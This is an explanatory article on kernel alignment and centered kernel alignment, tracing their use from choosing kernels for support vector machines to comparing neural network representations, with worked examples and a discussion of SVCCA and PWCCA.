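# Kernel alignment and the similarity of neural network representations

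## Comparing two networks through their responses to the same inputs

A kernel is a function that scores how alike two inputs are, and kernel alignment measures how closely the scores from two kernels agree across the same pairs of inputs. Cristianini and colleagues introduced the measure in 2001 to judge whether a kernel suits a classification task. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, corrected it by subtracting averages before comparing, a step called centering. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, applied the centered version to the layers of neural networks. This version, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), is now a common way to measure how similar two networks' internal representations are.

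Kornblith and colleagues asked whether networks with the same design but different random starting weights end up with similar internal responses, and whether a layer in one design has a counterpart in another. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare brain regions across species, as do cognitive scientists when they compare how people from different cultures organise concepts. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the three fields often duplicate each other's work under different names. Researchers in all three usually present both systems with the same stimuli, record the responses, and compare the records.

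### Why neurons cannot be matched one by one

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned weights, and usually passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number the layer outputs is the activation of one neuron.

The obvious way to compare two networks is to set neuron 1 beside neuron 1, neuron 2 beside neuron 2, and so on. This fails because the numbering is arbitrary. Suppose X holds a layer's activations, with one row per input, and the next layer multiplies them by weights W. Take any invertible matrix A, replace X by XA, and replace W by A⁻¹W. Then

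(XA)(A⁻¹W) = X(AA⁻¹)W = XW.

The next layer receives the same input as before. If A is a permutation matrix, it only reorders the neurons, but if it is a rotation, each new neuron is a weighted sum of the old ones, and no neuron in the changed layer has to resemble any neuron in the original.

In a linear network, the earlier weights can absorb the change too. If the layer computes X = ZV from inputs Z, replacing V with VA produces XA. The result is a second network with different weights and hidden activations but the same output for every input. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, used this freedom to build two-layer linear networks that solve the same task with almost arbitrary hidden activations, including one whose activations trace the outline of an elephant when plotted as points.

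Nonlinear functions remove much of this freedom. The layer after a ReLU can undo a rotation of its inputs, but the ReLU layer could not generally have produced those rotated activations, because some may be negative. Later weights also cannot generally undo a rotation made before the ReLU. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for each common nonlinearity, the invertible maps that later weights can undo when the maps are applied before it. For ReLU, these are only permutations combined with positive rescalings of single neurons.

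They checked this on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 passes through the data. A random permutation with rescaling reduced accuracy far less than a random rotation did. They also found that reordering and rescaling the neurons could not make two networks trained from different random starts match fully.

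### Activation matrices, kernels and Gram matrices

A comparison needs a fixed order, which the columns of X lack. The inputs have one because the experimenter chose them and both networks received the same ones.

Let n be the number of inputs. The activation matrix X, also called the representation, contains the responses of a layer in the first network. It has n rows, one per input, and p₁ columns, one per neuron. Y is the n-by-p₂ activation matrix for a layer of the second network. Row i of X and row i of Y are responses to the same input, but the columns do not correspond, and p₁ and p₂ may differ.

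A kernel k scores the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of their feature vectors. The simplest is the linear kernel, which uses each input's row of activations as its feature vector, so the score is the dot product of two rows. Other kernels first map the rows into another space, sometimes one with infinitely many dimensions. The Gaussian kernel's score, for instance, decreases with the distance between two rows. The scores for all pairs of n inputs form the n-by-n Gram matrix K, with entries K_ij = k(x_i, x_j). For the linear kernel, K = XXᵀ. Neuroscientists call it a representational similarity matrix.

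A simple example is a layer of two neurons that responds to three pictures, one each of a cat, a dog and a truck.

| Input | Raw activations | Centered activations | K with cat | K with dog | K with truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5, 2 | 2, 1 | 5 | 1 | −6 |
| Dog | 4, 0 | 1, −1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Truck | 0, 1 | −3, 0 | −6 | −3 | 9 |

The neurons' average activations are 3 and 1. Subtracting them gives the third column, and dot products between its rows give the scores in the remaining columns. The score for cat and dog is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1, and each animal has a negative score with the truck. Without centering, every score would be zero or more, with cat and dog at 20 and cat and truck at 2, because none of the raw activations is negative.

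Centering can also start from the Gram matrix K, which helps when a kernel's feature vectors are too long to write down. Cortes and colleagues gave the formula HKH for the centered Gram matrix, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. This subtracts each entry's row and column averages and adds back the overall average. The raw cat and dog score of 20 becomes 20 − 17 − 12 + 10 = 1, as in the table.

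Suppose a second network has three neurons, and its centered activations Y are (1, 0, 1) for the cat, (1, 1, 0) for the dog and (−2, −1, −1) for the truck. X and Y have different shapes, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but their Gram matrices are both 3 by 3. The Gram matrix of Y, called L, has rows (2, 1, −3), (1, 2, −3) and (−3, −3, 6).

The Frobenius inner product compares such tables by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products:

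⟨K, L⟩ = Tr(KᵀL) = Σ K_ij L_ij.

Here the inner product is 124. It is large partly because the same pairs of inputs are similar in both tables, and partly because some entries are large. The inner product of a matrix K with itself is its squared Frobenius norm, ‖K‖². Dividing the inner product of the two matrices by both their norms removes the effect of scale.

### The shape of a convolutional layer

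Representing each input as one row is more complicated for image networks, because a convolutional layer outputs a grid of vectors for each image. The layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces one number at each position. The grid is h positions high and w wide, and the vector at each position contains c numbers, called channels, one per filter.

A grid of responses must be reshaped to fit an n-by-p table. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this. The first turns each image's grid into one long row, giving an n-by-hwc table. A layer with a 32-by-32 grid and 128 channels then has 131,072 columns. The second gives every position its own row, giving an nhw-by-c table. This table has only 128 columns, but 1,000 images produce 1,024,000 rows, and the Gram matrix grows accordingly.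 The choice also changes the comparison, because each column in the first table combines which filter responded with where it responded.

### Permutation, orthogonal and linear invariance

An index is invariant to a transformation if its score doesn't change when the transformation is applied to either representation. Choosing which invariances an index should have means deciding which differences between representations to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the families of transformations to which researchers have argued an index should be invariant. Three of these families are nested.

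Permutation invariance is the strictest kind. X and XP count as the same when P only reorders the columns, so two layers match perfectly only if each neuron in one has an identical neuron in the other. Almost every similarity index has at least this invariance. Plain subtraction lacks it because, as Williams and colleagues pointed out, X − XP is nonzero in all but special cases, even though the two layers contain the same neurons.

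A similarity measure with orthogonal invariance is also unchanged by rotations and reflections, so replacing X with XQ has no effect whenever QᵀQ = I. Multiplying by Q can mix individual neurons together, but it preserves every distance and angle between the inputs' representations. Linear-kernel Gram matrices have this invariance because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

An index with invertible linear invariance is unaffected by any A that a following layer could undo, including maps that stretch some directions and squash others, so it doesn't depend on distances or angles. If the first neuron in the example responded ten times as strongly, the centered score for cat and dog would rise from 1 to 199, but the index would not change.

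The one-line algebra above seems to support the loosest of the three, invariance to any invertible linear transformation, and Raghu and colleagues made that argument in 2017. Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections. The first is that a measure with this invariance is useless for wide layers. If a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, and X and Y are both invertible, then Y = X(X⁻¹Y), so each is a linear transformation of the other. Every such pair must get the same score, whatever the networks have learned. The second is that scale carries information. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions of variation. Kornblith and colleagues recommended orthogonal invariance, together with invariance to multiplying the whole representation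 by one positive constant.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show how much this choice matters. They took 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers and tried to reconstruct each layer from its partner, using rotations alone, then rotations with a change of overall scale, then any linear map plus a constant. Each family of maps contains the previous one, so the fit could only improve at each step. But some pairs that looked far apart under rotation looked nearly identical under the most flexible maps. Saying that two layers are "80% similar" therefore means little without specifying which maps the similarity index ignores.

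### Three meanings of functional equivalence

People usually compare representations because they want to know whether two networks do the same job. That phrase has at least three meanings.

In the simplest sense, two networks are similar if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. This is easy to check for classifiers, because output 3 stands for the same class in both. Equal accuracy is not enough, since two networks can each be right 90% of the time and err on different images. Even full agreement on the tested inputs doesn't show that the networks agree on others. Klabunde and colleagues warn that easy inputs can hide differences that unfamiliar ones would reveal.

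In a second sense, two layers are equivalent if linear readouts can recover the same targets from both equally well. A linear readout is a weight vector w, fitted so that Xw predicts some target z, such as whether the picture shows an animal. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) starts from the common premise that the next layer can easily access whatever a linear readout can recover.

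The effect of a linear change to X depends on how the readout is fitted. If the weights are unrestricted, any invertible change A makes no difference, because the weights A⁻¹w give the same output on XA as w gives on X. Researchers usually penalise large weights, which keeps the readout from relying on faint signals. Rotating X does not change the length of w, so the penalty stays the same, but stretching or squashing X can increase the weights needed for the same output, and so the penalty. Penalised readouts are therefore unaffected by roughly the same changes as orthogonally invariant indexes, which is some reason to expect the two to agree.

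The third meaning is interchangeability, meaning that the later layers of one network can use the output of the other's early layers, perhaps through a simple trained connector. Researchers call this test model stitching. Stitching may work in only one direction. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a layer's input and output. The layer itself maps the input to the output, but if it discards information, no connector can recover it from the output.

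An index can capture one of these meanings and miss another. If two networks have identical hidden layers but different final weights, any index computed on the hidden layers gives a perfect score and the same readouts are available from both, yet the networks classify differently. The elephant network, in contrast, gives the same outputs as an ordinary solution to its task, but its Gram matrix is unrelated to the task's structure. Braun and colleagues did something similar with a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set.

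Ordinary training may never produce those constructions. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions most robust to noise in the weights all share one Gram matrix, so function does determine geometry under some conditions. Almudévar and Ortega found a partial link between the two in trained classifiers. As two layers came closer to reconstructing each other perfectly, stitching them became almost certain to preserve at least 95% of the original accuracy, but stitching often did as well between layers that reconstructed each other badly. They only paired networks of the same broad type, so the result may not hold across different designs.

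There is also no set of known correct similarities to test an index against. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), who benchmarked 24 such indexes in *ReSi*, attribute this to the many ways in which models can differ, such as accuracy, robustness, and whether they rely on texture or shape. An index that detects one of these differences may miss another.

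## Kernel alignment for support vector machines, 2001 to 2012

Kernel alignment began as a quick way to choose a kernel for a support vector machine. This classifier separates two classes of examples with a flat boundary, placed so that the gap to the nearest examples on each side is as wide as possible. Many problems have no flat boundary in the original measurements. No straight line separates the points inside a circle from those outside it, for instance, but once each point (u, v) has a third coordinate u² + v², a flat plane does. A kernel gives the machine such extra features without computing them. The trained machine classifies a new input x by the sign of

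f(x) = Σ α_j k(x, x_j) + b,

where the x_j are training inputs, and training sets the numbers α_j and b. Training also uses only kernel values.

The kernel therefore fixes which inputs count as similar before any learning takes place. A Gaussian kernel that is too narrow makes every input similar only to itself, and one that is too wide makes all inputs look alike. Kernels are usually chosen by cross-validation, which involves training a classifier with each candidate kernel and comparing their errors on held-out examples. The computation required grows quickly with the number of settings. *A study on multi-scale kernel optimisation via centered kernel-target alignment* (2016) deals with kernels with a separate width for every input feature, for which cross-validation is impractical. Ten possible widths for each of 20 features would give 10²⁰ kernels to try.

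### Scoring a kernel against the labels

Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues (2001), in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed scoring a kernel before training anything. They defined the alignment of two kernels, on a sample of n inputs, as the inner product of their Gram matrices divided by both norms:

A(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each written as a vector of n² numbers. For Gram matrices, it lies between 0 and 1.

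To judge how well a kernel suits a task, they replaced L with a matrix made from the labels. Let y be the column of n labels, each +1 or −1. The matrix yyᵀ then has +1 for every pair of inputs in the same class and −1 for every pair in different classes. They called this the ideal kernel, since it already contains the answer. Its norm is n, so

A(K, yyᵀ) = yᵀKy / (n‖K‖).

In the earlier example of a cat, a dog and a truck, suppose the task is to recognise animals, so that y = (1, 1, −1). For the raw activations, yᵀKy is 82 and ‖K‖ is about 43.7, which gives an alignment of 82/(3 × 43.7) = 0.63.

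An alignment score from one sample is useful only if another sample would give a similar score. For kernels whose feature vectors have length 1, Cristianini and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the alignment measured on n examples lies within C√(8 ln(2/δ)/n) of a fixed value, where C depends on the sample. They showed that replacing one example changes each of the averages that make up the alignment by at most 4/n, then used McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result, to limit the total fluctuation. The fixed value differs slightly from the alignment over the whole population because a small sample gives too much weight to each input's similarity to itself.

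They also worked out when adding two kernels helps. If A₁ and A₂ are their alignments with the labels, the alignment of the sum is

(‖K₁‖A₁ + ‖K₂‖A₂) / ‖K₁ + K₂‖.

If two kernels of equal norm each have an alignment of 0.5 with the labels, their sum has an alignment of 0.5 when the kernels are identical and 0.71 when they have zero alignment with each other. The best kernels to combine are therefore those with high alignment with the labels and low alignment with each other.

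In their experiments, they applied this idea to the pieces of a single kernel. They computed the Gram matrix of all examples, labelled and unlabelled, and found its eigenvectors v_i, each of which gives a simple kernel v_iv_iᵀ. They then added these kernels, weighting each by how well it matched the known labels. The table gives the alignment before and after this step for a linear kernel on two data sets, averaged over 20 random splits.

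| Share labelled | Breast cancer, labelled | Breast cancer, unlabelled | Ionosphere, labelled | Ionosphere, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.076 → 0.228 | 0.092 → 0.219 | 0.207 → 0.240 | 0.240 → 0.257 |
| 50% | 0.075 → 0.242 | 0.084 → 0.181 | 0.210 → 0.257 | 0.216 → 0.202 |
| 20% | 0.072 → 0.273 | 0.081 → 0.034 | 0.227 → 0.326 | 0.210 → 0.118 |

With many labels, the improvement on the breast cancer data carried over to the unlabelled examples. With few labels, the weights overfitted, and alignment rose most on the labelled examples but fell on the rest. Kandola, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (2002), in *Optimizing Kernel Alignment over Combinations of Kernel*, concluded that the optimisation needs a penalty on the weights for the gain to carry over to test data.

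Higher alignment barely improved the support vector machine itself. On the breast cancer data with a Gaussian kernel, Cristianini and colleagues saw only a very slight drop in test error, at the 80% and 50% splits.

### What centering corrects

The original definition also had trouble with classes of unequal size. Kandola and Shawe-Taylor (2003), in *Refining Kernels for Regression and Uneven Classification Problems*, modified it for such data. In the same year Meilă, in *Data Centering in Feature Space*, showed how to shift data in feature space using only kernel values, in order to improve the numerical behaviour of kernel machines. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2010), in *Two-Stage Learning Kernel Algorithms*, then built centering into the definition of alignment:

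ρ(K, L) = ⟨HKH, HLH⟩ / (‖HKH‖ ‖HLH‖).

Both the centering and the division matter. Some earlier criteria, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), lack the division.

A two-point example shows why centering matters. Suppose a fraction a of all inputs lie at the point (−1, 0) and have the label −1, while the rest lie at (1, 0) and have the label +1. The kernel is K(x, x′) = x·x′ + 1. Two inputs at the same point score 2, and two inputs at different points score 0. Let s = a² + (1 − a)² be the chance that two inputs drawn at random lie at the same point. The average of K² is then 4s, the average of K times the label target is 2s, and the average of the squared target is 1. The uncentered alignment is therefore

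2s / √(4s) = √s = √(a² + (1 − a)²).

A vertical line through the origin separates the classes for any value of a. But the alignment is 0.707 for balanced classes and rises to 0.906 when a is 0.1, although the problem is no easier. Imbalance can even raise the alignment of a useless kernel. A kernel that gives every pair the score 1 doesn't distinguish between inputs, but its uncentered alignment with the labels is (1 − 2a)², or 0.64 when a is 0.1.

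The "+1" in the kernel acts as an extra feature with the same value for every input, so centering makes it zero. The remaining feature, the horizontal coordinate, equals the label at every input, and subtracting the average from each keeps them equal. The centered kernel and the centered target are therefore identical, so ρ is 1 for every mixture of the two classes. In the animal example, centering raises the alignment from 0.63 to 0.95.

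Cortes and colleagues tested the two definitions on real data in the 2012 version of their work. For each of five tasks, they correlated the alignment of several Gaussian kernels of different widths with the kernels' accuracy.

| Task | Correlation with accuracy, centered | Correlation with accuracy, uncentered |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematics (regression) | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Ionosphere (regression) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
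| German (classification) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Spambase (classification) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Splice (classification) | 0.95 | −0.45 |

On the splice task, the kernel with the highest uncentered alignment would tend to be a bad one. On three of the other tasks, centering made almost no difference. Each correlation was computed from only six to eight kernels from one family, so the table is better evidence that uncentered alignment can fail than that centered alignment is generally reliable.

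Another way to remove an average is to subtract the mean kernel value from every entry of the Gram matrix, as the usual correlation coefficient would, instead of subtracting the mean feature vector from every input. In the two-point example this also gives a score of 1. But the result no longer describes a set of feature vectors. The raw Gram matrix for the cat, dog and truck has an average entry of 10, and the truck's score with itself is 1. Subtracting 10 would make that score −9, which is impossible because an input's score with itself is a squared length.

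Cortes and colleagues preferred to center the features because doing so does not change the set of possible linear classifiers. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of features plus an offset, so changing the offset can compensate for shifting every feature vector by the same amount. Centering the features also makes the kernel values average zero, but the reverse does not hold.

### Learning a combination of kernels

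Cortes and colleagues wanted a better alignment measure to learn kernels from data. The user supplies several base kernels K₁, K₂ and so on, and the algorithm finds a weight μ_k ≥ 0 for each. The weighted sum is also a valid kernel, which a support vector machine or a regression method then uses. By 2010 researchers had proposed many ways to find the weights, but few reliably beat giving every kernel the same weight. Gönen and Alpaydin's 2011 survey, *Multiple Kernel Learning Algorithms*, found that the methods may not differ much in accuracy.

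The simpler of their two main algorithms, align, sets each kernel's weight in proportion to its own centered alignment with the labels. This takes little computation, but it doesn't account for overlap between kernels, so if the user supplies the same kernel twice, that kernel gets twice the influence.

The second algorithm, alignf, chooses all the weights together so as to maximise the alignment of the combined kernel. It needs two sets of numbers:

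b_k = ⟨HK_kH, yyᵀ⟩ and M_kl = ⟨HK_kH, HK_lH⟩.

The first measures how well each kernel matches the labels, and the second how much each pair of kernels overlaps. Apart from a constant factor, the alignment of the combined kernel is

μᵀb / √(μᵀMμ).

If the weights could be negative, the best choice would be proportional to M⁻¹b. To keep them at zero or above, alignf minimises

vᵀMv − 2vᵀb, with every v_k ≥ 0,

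and then rescales v to length 1. To see why this works, write v as cμ, where c is a positive number. For a given μ the best c is μᵀb/(μᵀMμ), and substituting it leaves −(μᵀb)²/(μᵀMμ), so the smallest value belongs to the μ with the highest alignment. A problem of this kind, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, is called a quadratic program, and standard software solves it efficiently.

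Suppose three kernels of equal norm match the labels equally well, but the first two are nearly identical and the third has no overlap with either. The align method gives each kernel a third of the total weight, so the two near-duplicates together get two thirds. The alignf method gives each near-duplicate about a quarter and the third kernel half.

The experiments compared both methods against equal kernel weights and against one-stage methods, which learn the weights and the predictor in a single optimisation. The base kernels were the same Gaussian kernels as before. Errors are root-mean-square for the two regression tasks and percentages of wrong labels for the others.

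| Task | Equal weights | One-stage | align | alignf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematics | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.115 |
| Ionosphere | 0.479 | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.444 |
| German | 25.9% | 26.0% | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| Spambase | 18.7% | 20.9% | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| Splice | 15.2% | 15.3% | 15.1% | 13.9% |

The alignf method had the lowest error on every task. Its advantage over equal weights was statistically significant on all but spambase, though at a lenient threshold (a one-sided test at p = 0.1, over five splits of the data). The gains were modest except on kinematics, and they did not correspond closely to changes in alignment. On splice, alignf raised the alignment from 0.122 to 0.124 while cutting the error by 1.3 percentage points, and the one-stage method lowered the alignment to 0.105 with almost no change in error.

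Cortes and colleagues then classified product reviews as positive or negative, using one kernel for each of the 4,000 most common two-word phrases. They used align because alignf gives most kernels a weight of zero, and earlier results suggested that such sparse weights do not help in this setting. Compared with equal weights, align reduced the error from 25.8% to 24.3% for books, 24.3% to 21.4% for DVDs, 18.8% to 16.6% for electronics and 20.1% to 17.2% for kitchen goods. The one-stage method did worse than equal weights in all four categories.

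They also tried adding alignment to a one-stage method. On the kinematics and ionosphere datasets, the combined method did not perform significantly better than alignf and produced nearly the same weights.

### From high alignment to an accurate predictor

Cortes and colleagues backed these experiments with two theoretical results. One is a concentration bound, which compares the alignment ρ̂ measured on n inputs with the alignment ρ over the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, in the 2010 version,

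|ρ − ρ̂| ≤ 18β [3/n + 4√(ln(6/δ)/(2n))].

The 2012 version has an 8 in place of the 4, which makes the bound looser. The factor β compares the largest kernel values with typical centered ones and is never below 1. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of inputs halves it. Unlike the 2001 result, this one concerns the population alignment directly.

The constants are too large for the bound to be very useful in practice. Both alignments lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot differ by more than 1. Even with β = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound does not fall below 1 until there are about 12,500 inputs, and the Gaussian-kernel experiments used at most 1,000.

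The other result, Theorem 13 in the 2012 version, links alignment to accuracy. It concerns a specific predictor, which scores an input x by averaging the labels of all other inputs, each weighted by its centered similarity to x:

h(x) = E[y′K_c(x, x′)] / √E[K_c²].

Here K_c is the centered kernel, y′ is the label of x′, and the average in the numerator runs over x′. The predicted class is the sign of h(x). The theorem states that the share of inputs it gets wrong is at most

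1 − ρ/Γ,

where ρ is the centered alignment between the kernel and the labels. To define Γ, take the root-mean-square similarity of each input to all the others, find the largest such value, and divide it by the root-mean-square over all pairs. Γ is therefore at least 1, and it is large when a few inputs have unusually strong similarities.

The proof uses the product yh(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The product never exceeds Γ, and its average over all inputs is ρ. The average can reach ρ only if at least a share ρ/Γ of the products are positive, so at least that share of the predictions must be right.

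The average of yh(x) equals ρ only when the two classes are equally common, a condition the published statement omits. For unbalanced classes, it equals ρ times the variance of the labels. In the two-point example with a = 0.1, ρ is 1 but the average is 0.36, so this proof supports only the weaker bound 1 − 0.36ρ/Γ.

Cristianini and colleagues had published a similar theorem for uncentered kernels in 2001. Cortes and colleagues found that its proof was wrong because it implicitly assumed that the uncentered counterpart of Γ is 1. That is true only if the largest of a set of values equals their average, which happens only when all the values are equal.

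Even the corrected guarantee is weak at the alignments seen in practice. On splice, alignf reached an alignment of 0.124. With balanced classes and Γ at its minimum of 1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 87.6%, while random guessing would give 50%. The support vector machine's actual error was 13.9%. The theorem shows that perfect alignment implies a perfect predictor when Γ is 1, but it does not explain why small gains in alignment accompanied better accuracy in the experiments.

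### Accurate kernels with low alignment

Cortes and colleagues also noted that their guarantee had not shown good alignment to be necessary for a good classifier. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt (2026), in *The Confidence Score*, give an example where it isn't. The example has eight inputs, four in each class, and a kernel that splits each class into two pairs. The two members of a pair have a similarity of 1, and all other similarities between different inputs are 0. Each input has the same label as its partner, so a classifier can predict every input's label from the others without error. But the target yyᵀ also has high similarity between pairs of the same class, and the centered alignment is only 0.577. As the number of pairs grows, the alignment tends to zero while the accuracy stays perfect.

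Real classes often consist of several separate clusters too. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt chose the width of a Gaussian kernel by maximising centered alignment, and compared the resulting accuracy with the best that any width gave. It was slightly lower on the wine data (97.8% against 98.9%), but much lower on the glass data (77.1% against 89.9%) and the sonar data (70.7% against 87.0%). They were promoting a rival measure, which did better on all three datasets, so their choice of data could have favoured it, but the pairs example does not depend on that choice.

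These results are compatible with the high correlations in the 2012 experiments, because alignment and accuracy can rise and fall together over a coarse range of kernel widths and still peak at different widths. High alignment with the labels is therefore good evidence that a kernel groups each class together, but low alignment doesn't rule out that a classifier could use the kernel well.

### From a label target to a second network

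Comparing two networks means replacing yyᵀ with the Gram matrix of a second network. The definition of centered alignment allows this, and the concentration bound still applies because it covers any two kernels with bounded values. The guarantee about predictors no longer applies, because its predictor averages the labels and its proof relies on the target being made from them.

Two networks can have high alignment and still differ in the label information they contain. Suppose the classes are balanced and the second network's centered activations Y have no correlation with the label y, so that Yᵀy = 0. The first network's activations X consist of Y plus one neuron whose activation is a multiple of y. The Gram matrices are then L = YYᵀ and K = L + t·yyᵀ, where t > 0 depends on how strongly the added neuron responds. For a suitable t, the centered alignment between K and L is 0.9. A linear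 readout on X recovers every label from the added neuron, but the best linear readout on Y does no better than a constant guess.

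## Canonical correlation measures: SVCCA and PWCCA

Two years before CKA, *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer et al., 2017) used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare the layers of neural networks. CCA, a statistical method from the 1930s, finds the pairs of directions in two representations that correlate most.

They treated each neuron as its list of responses to the n inputs, which is one column of X. A layer then corresponds to the subspace of all weighted sums of its columns. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can use anything in that subspace, whichever neurons span it. Replacing X by XA changes the neurons but not the subspace, and the next layer's weights can compensate for the change, so on this view the change should not affect a similarity score. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*,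 gave the same reason for choosing CCA.

### From correlated directions to one score

A direction in X is a set of weights w, one per neuron, and Xw contains one number per input. CCA first looks for the weights w₁ and v₁ that give the highest correlation between the two networks:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv).

It then finds a second pair with the highest correlation ρ₂ such that Xw₂ is uncorrelated with Xw₁ and Yv₂ with Yv₁. This continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. If that layer has p₁ neurons, this gives p₁ canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1.

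A direct formula replaces the search when no neuron in a layer is a weighted sum of the others. The matrix

Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

spans the same subspace as X, but its columns are uncorrelated and have length 1. Q_Y is the same for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, which are the factors by which this matrix stretches space along its main axes. Replacing X by XA only rotates Q_X, and a rotation leaves singular values unchanged, so CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map.

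Two summaries turn the list into one score:

mean correlation = (1/p₁) Σ ρ_i and mean squared correlation = (1/p₁) Σ ρ_i².

Correlations of 1 and 0 have the same mean as two correlations of 0.5, but their mean square is 0.5 instead of 0.25. The mean square is therefore higher for a few strong correlations than for many moderate ones with the same mean. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the mean square also equals the share of the variance in Q_X that a linear regression on Y explains.

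For layers of equal width, the mean correlation is 1 exactly when an invertible linear map relates them. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) uses this property. For layers of unequal width, a mean of 1 only requires the larger subspace to contain the smaller one. In the earlier example, where one network has all of Y's neurons plus one that carries the label, every canonical correlation is 1 even though Y does not carry the label.

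### SVCCA and the order in which layers settle

The mean canonical correlation counts every direction equally, however little variance it has. Suppose two layers of 200 neurons share 50 high-variance directions, and their other 150 directions are low-variance, unrelated noise. With enough inputs, about 50 correlations are near 1 and the rest are near 0, so the mean is only about 0.25.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) removes low-variance directions before running CCA. A singular value decomposition splits each layer's centered activations into uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. SVCCA keeps enough of the top directions to explain 99% of the variance, then averages the CCA correlations between the two layers. If the noise in the example makes up less than 1% of the variance, the score can rise to nearly 1. The formula in Raghu and colleagues' appendix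 sums the singular values, but variance is proportional to their squares, so the formula keeps at least as many directions as a true 99% threshold, and often more.

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to study the order in which layers learn. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network (which has connections that skip layers) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At several points in training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form first, and later layers followed, except for the very top ones.

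If early layers settle early, there is little point in continuing to train them. Raghu and colleagues therefore froze layers one after another, so that in a ten-layer network the third would stop changing 30% of the way through training. This saved computation and, averaged over ten runs, slightly improved accuracy on new images. The accompanying code repository, Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes this support for freezing as preliminary. Morcos and colleagues also found the bottom-up order, though less clearly, in recurrent language models using cosine and Euclidean distance, so it doesn't depend on CCA. Those simpler measures make sense here because a network's neurons keep their numbering during training.

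Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the directions that two networks share matter for the task. They trained two convolutional networks from different random starts and used SVCCA to rank the directions in a fully connected layer of 512 neurons. They then kept only the top directions of the layer's output, without retraining. Keeping 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all 512. Keeping random neurons or the most active ones instead required far more dimensions to reach that accuracy. A low average correlation over all 512 directions could therefore hide close agreement on the few that the classifier needs.

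### PWCCA and networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues found further evidence that many directions are unimportant. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. Instead of a cutoff, they proposed a weighted average, called projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA):

PWCCA = Σ α_iρ_i / Σ α_i, where α_i = Σ_j |h_iᵀx_j|.

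Here x_j is the j-th neuron's column in X, and h_i is Xw_i rescaled to length 1. The weight α_i is large when many neurons respond strongly along the i-th direction. Because the weights come from X alone, swapping the two layers can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains.

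To test the weighting, Morcos and colleagues made artificial layers of 200 neurons with 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 dimensions held a signal common to both layers, and the rest held separate noise. As the signal's share fell, the unweighted mean dropped sharply, PWCCA changed little, and SVCCA dropped by an amount in between. But they made the noise fainter than the signal, as SVCCA and PWCCA both assume, so the experiment did not test that assumption.

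Morcos and colleagues' main experiment compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, and five of the same design on a single shuffled set of labels. No rule links shuffled labels to images, so the second group could only memorise them. Both groups reached almost zero training error. They then computed the PWCCA distance (1 minus the PWCCA score) between pairs of networks, layer by layer.

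In the early layers, all pairs were about equally similar. In later layers, the generalising networks were clearly more alike than the memorising ones. Two memorising networks were no more alike than a memorising network and a generalising one, even though the two memorising networks had learned the same labels. At the output, both groups agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but only the generalising networks also agreed on test images. The memorising networks thus classified the training images the same way using different internal representations. Plain CCA showed the same broad pattern, but not the increase in similarity among generalising networks in the last two layers.

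They also varied the width of the networks from a quarter to seven times the standard size. Wider networks were more alike, and across pairs the correlation between PWCCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Since greater width could raise both accuracy and similarity, this doesn't show that similarity predicts accuracy among networks of one size. A separate set of 200 networks with one design fell into five groups by CCA distance, which corresponded to the learning rate. Sorting the networks by accuracy on new images and by robustness to filter deletion gave almost the same groups, so differences in representation accompanied differences in behaviour.

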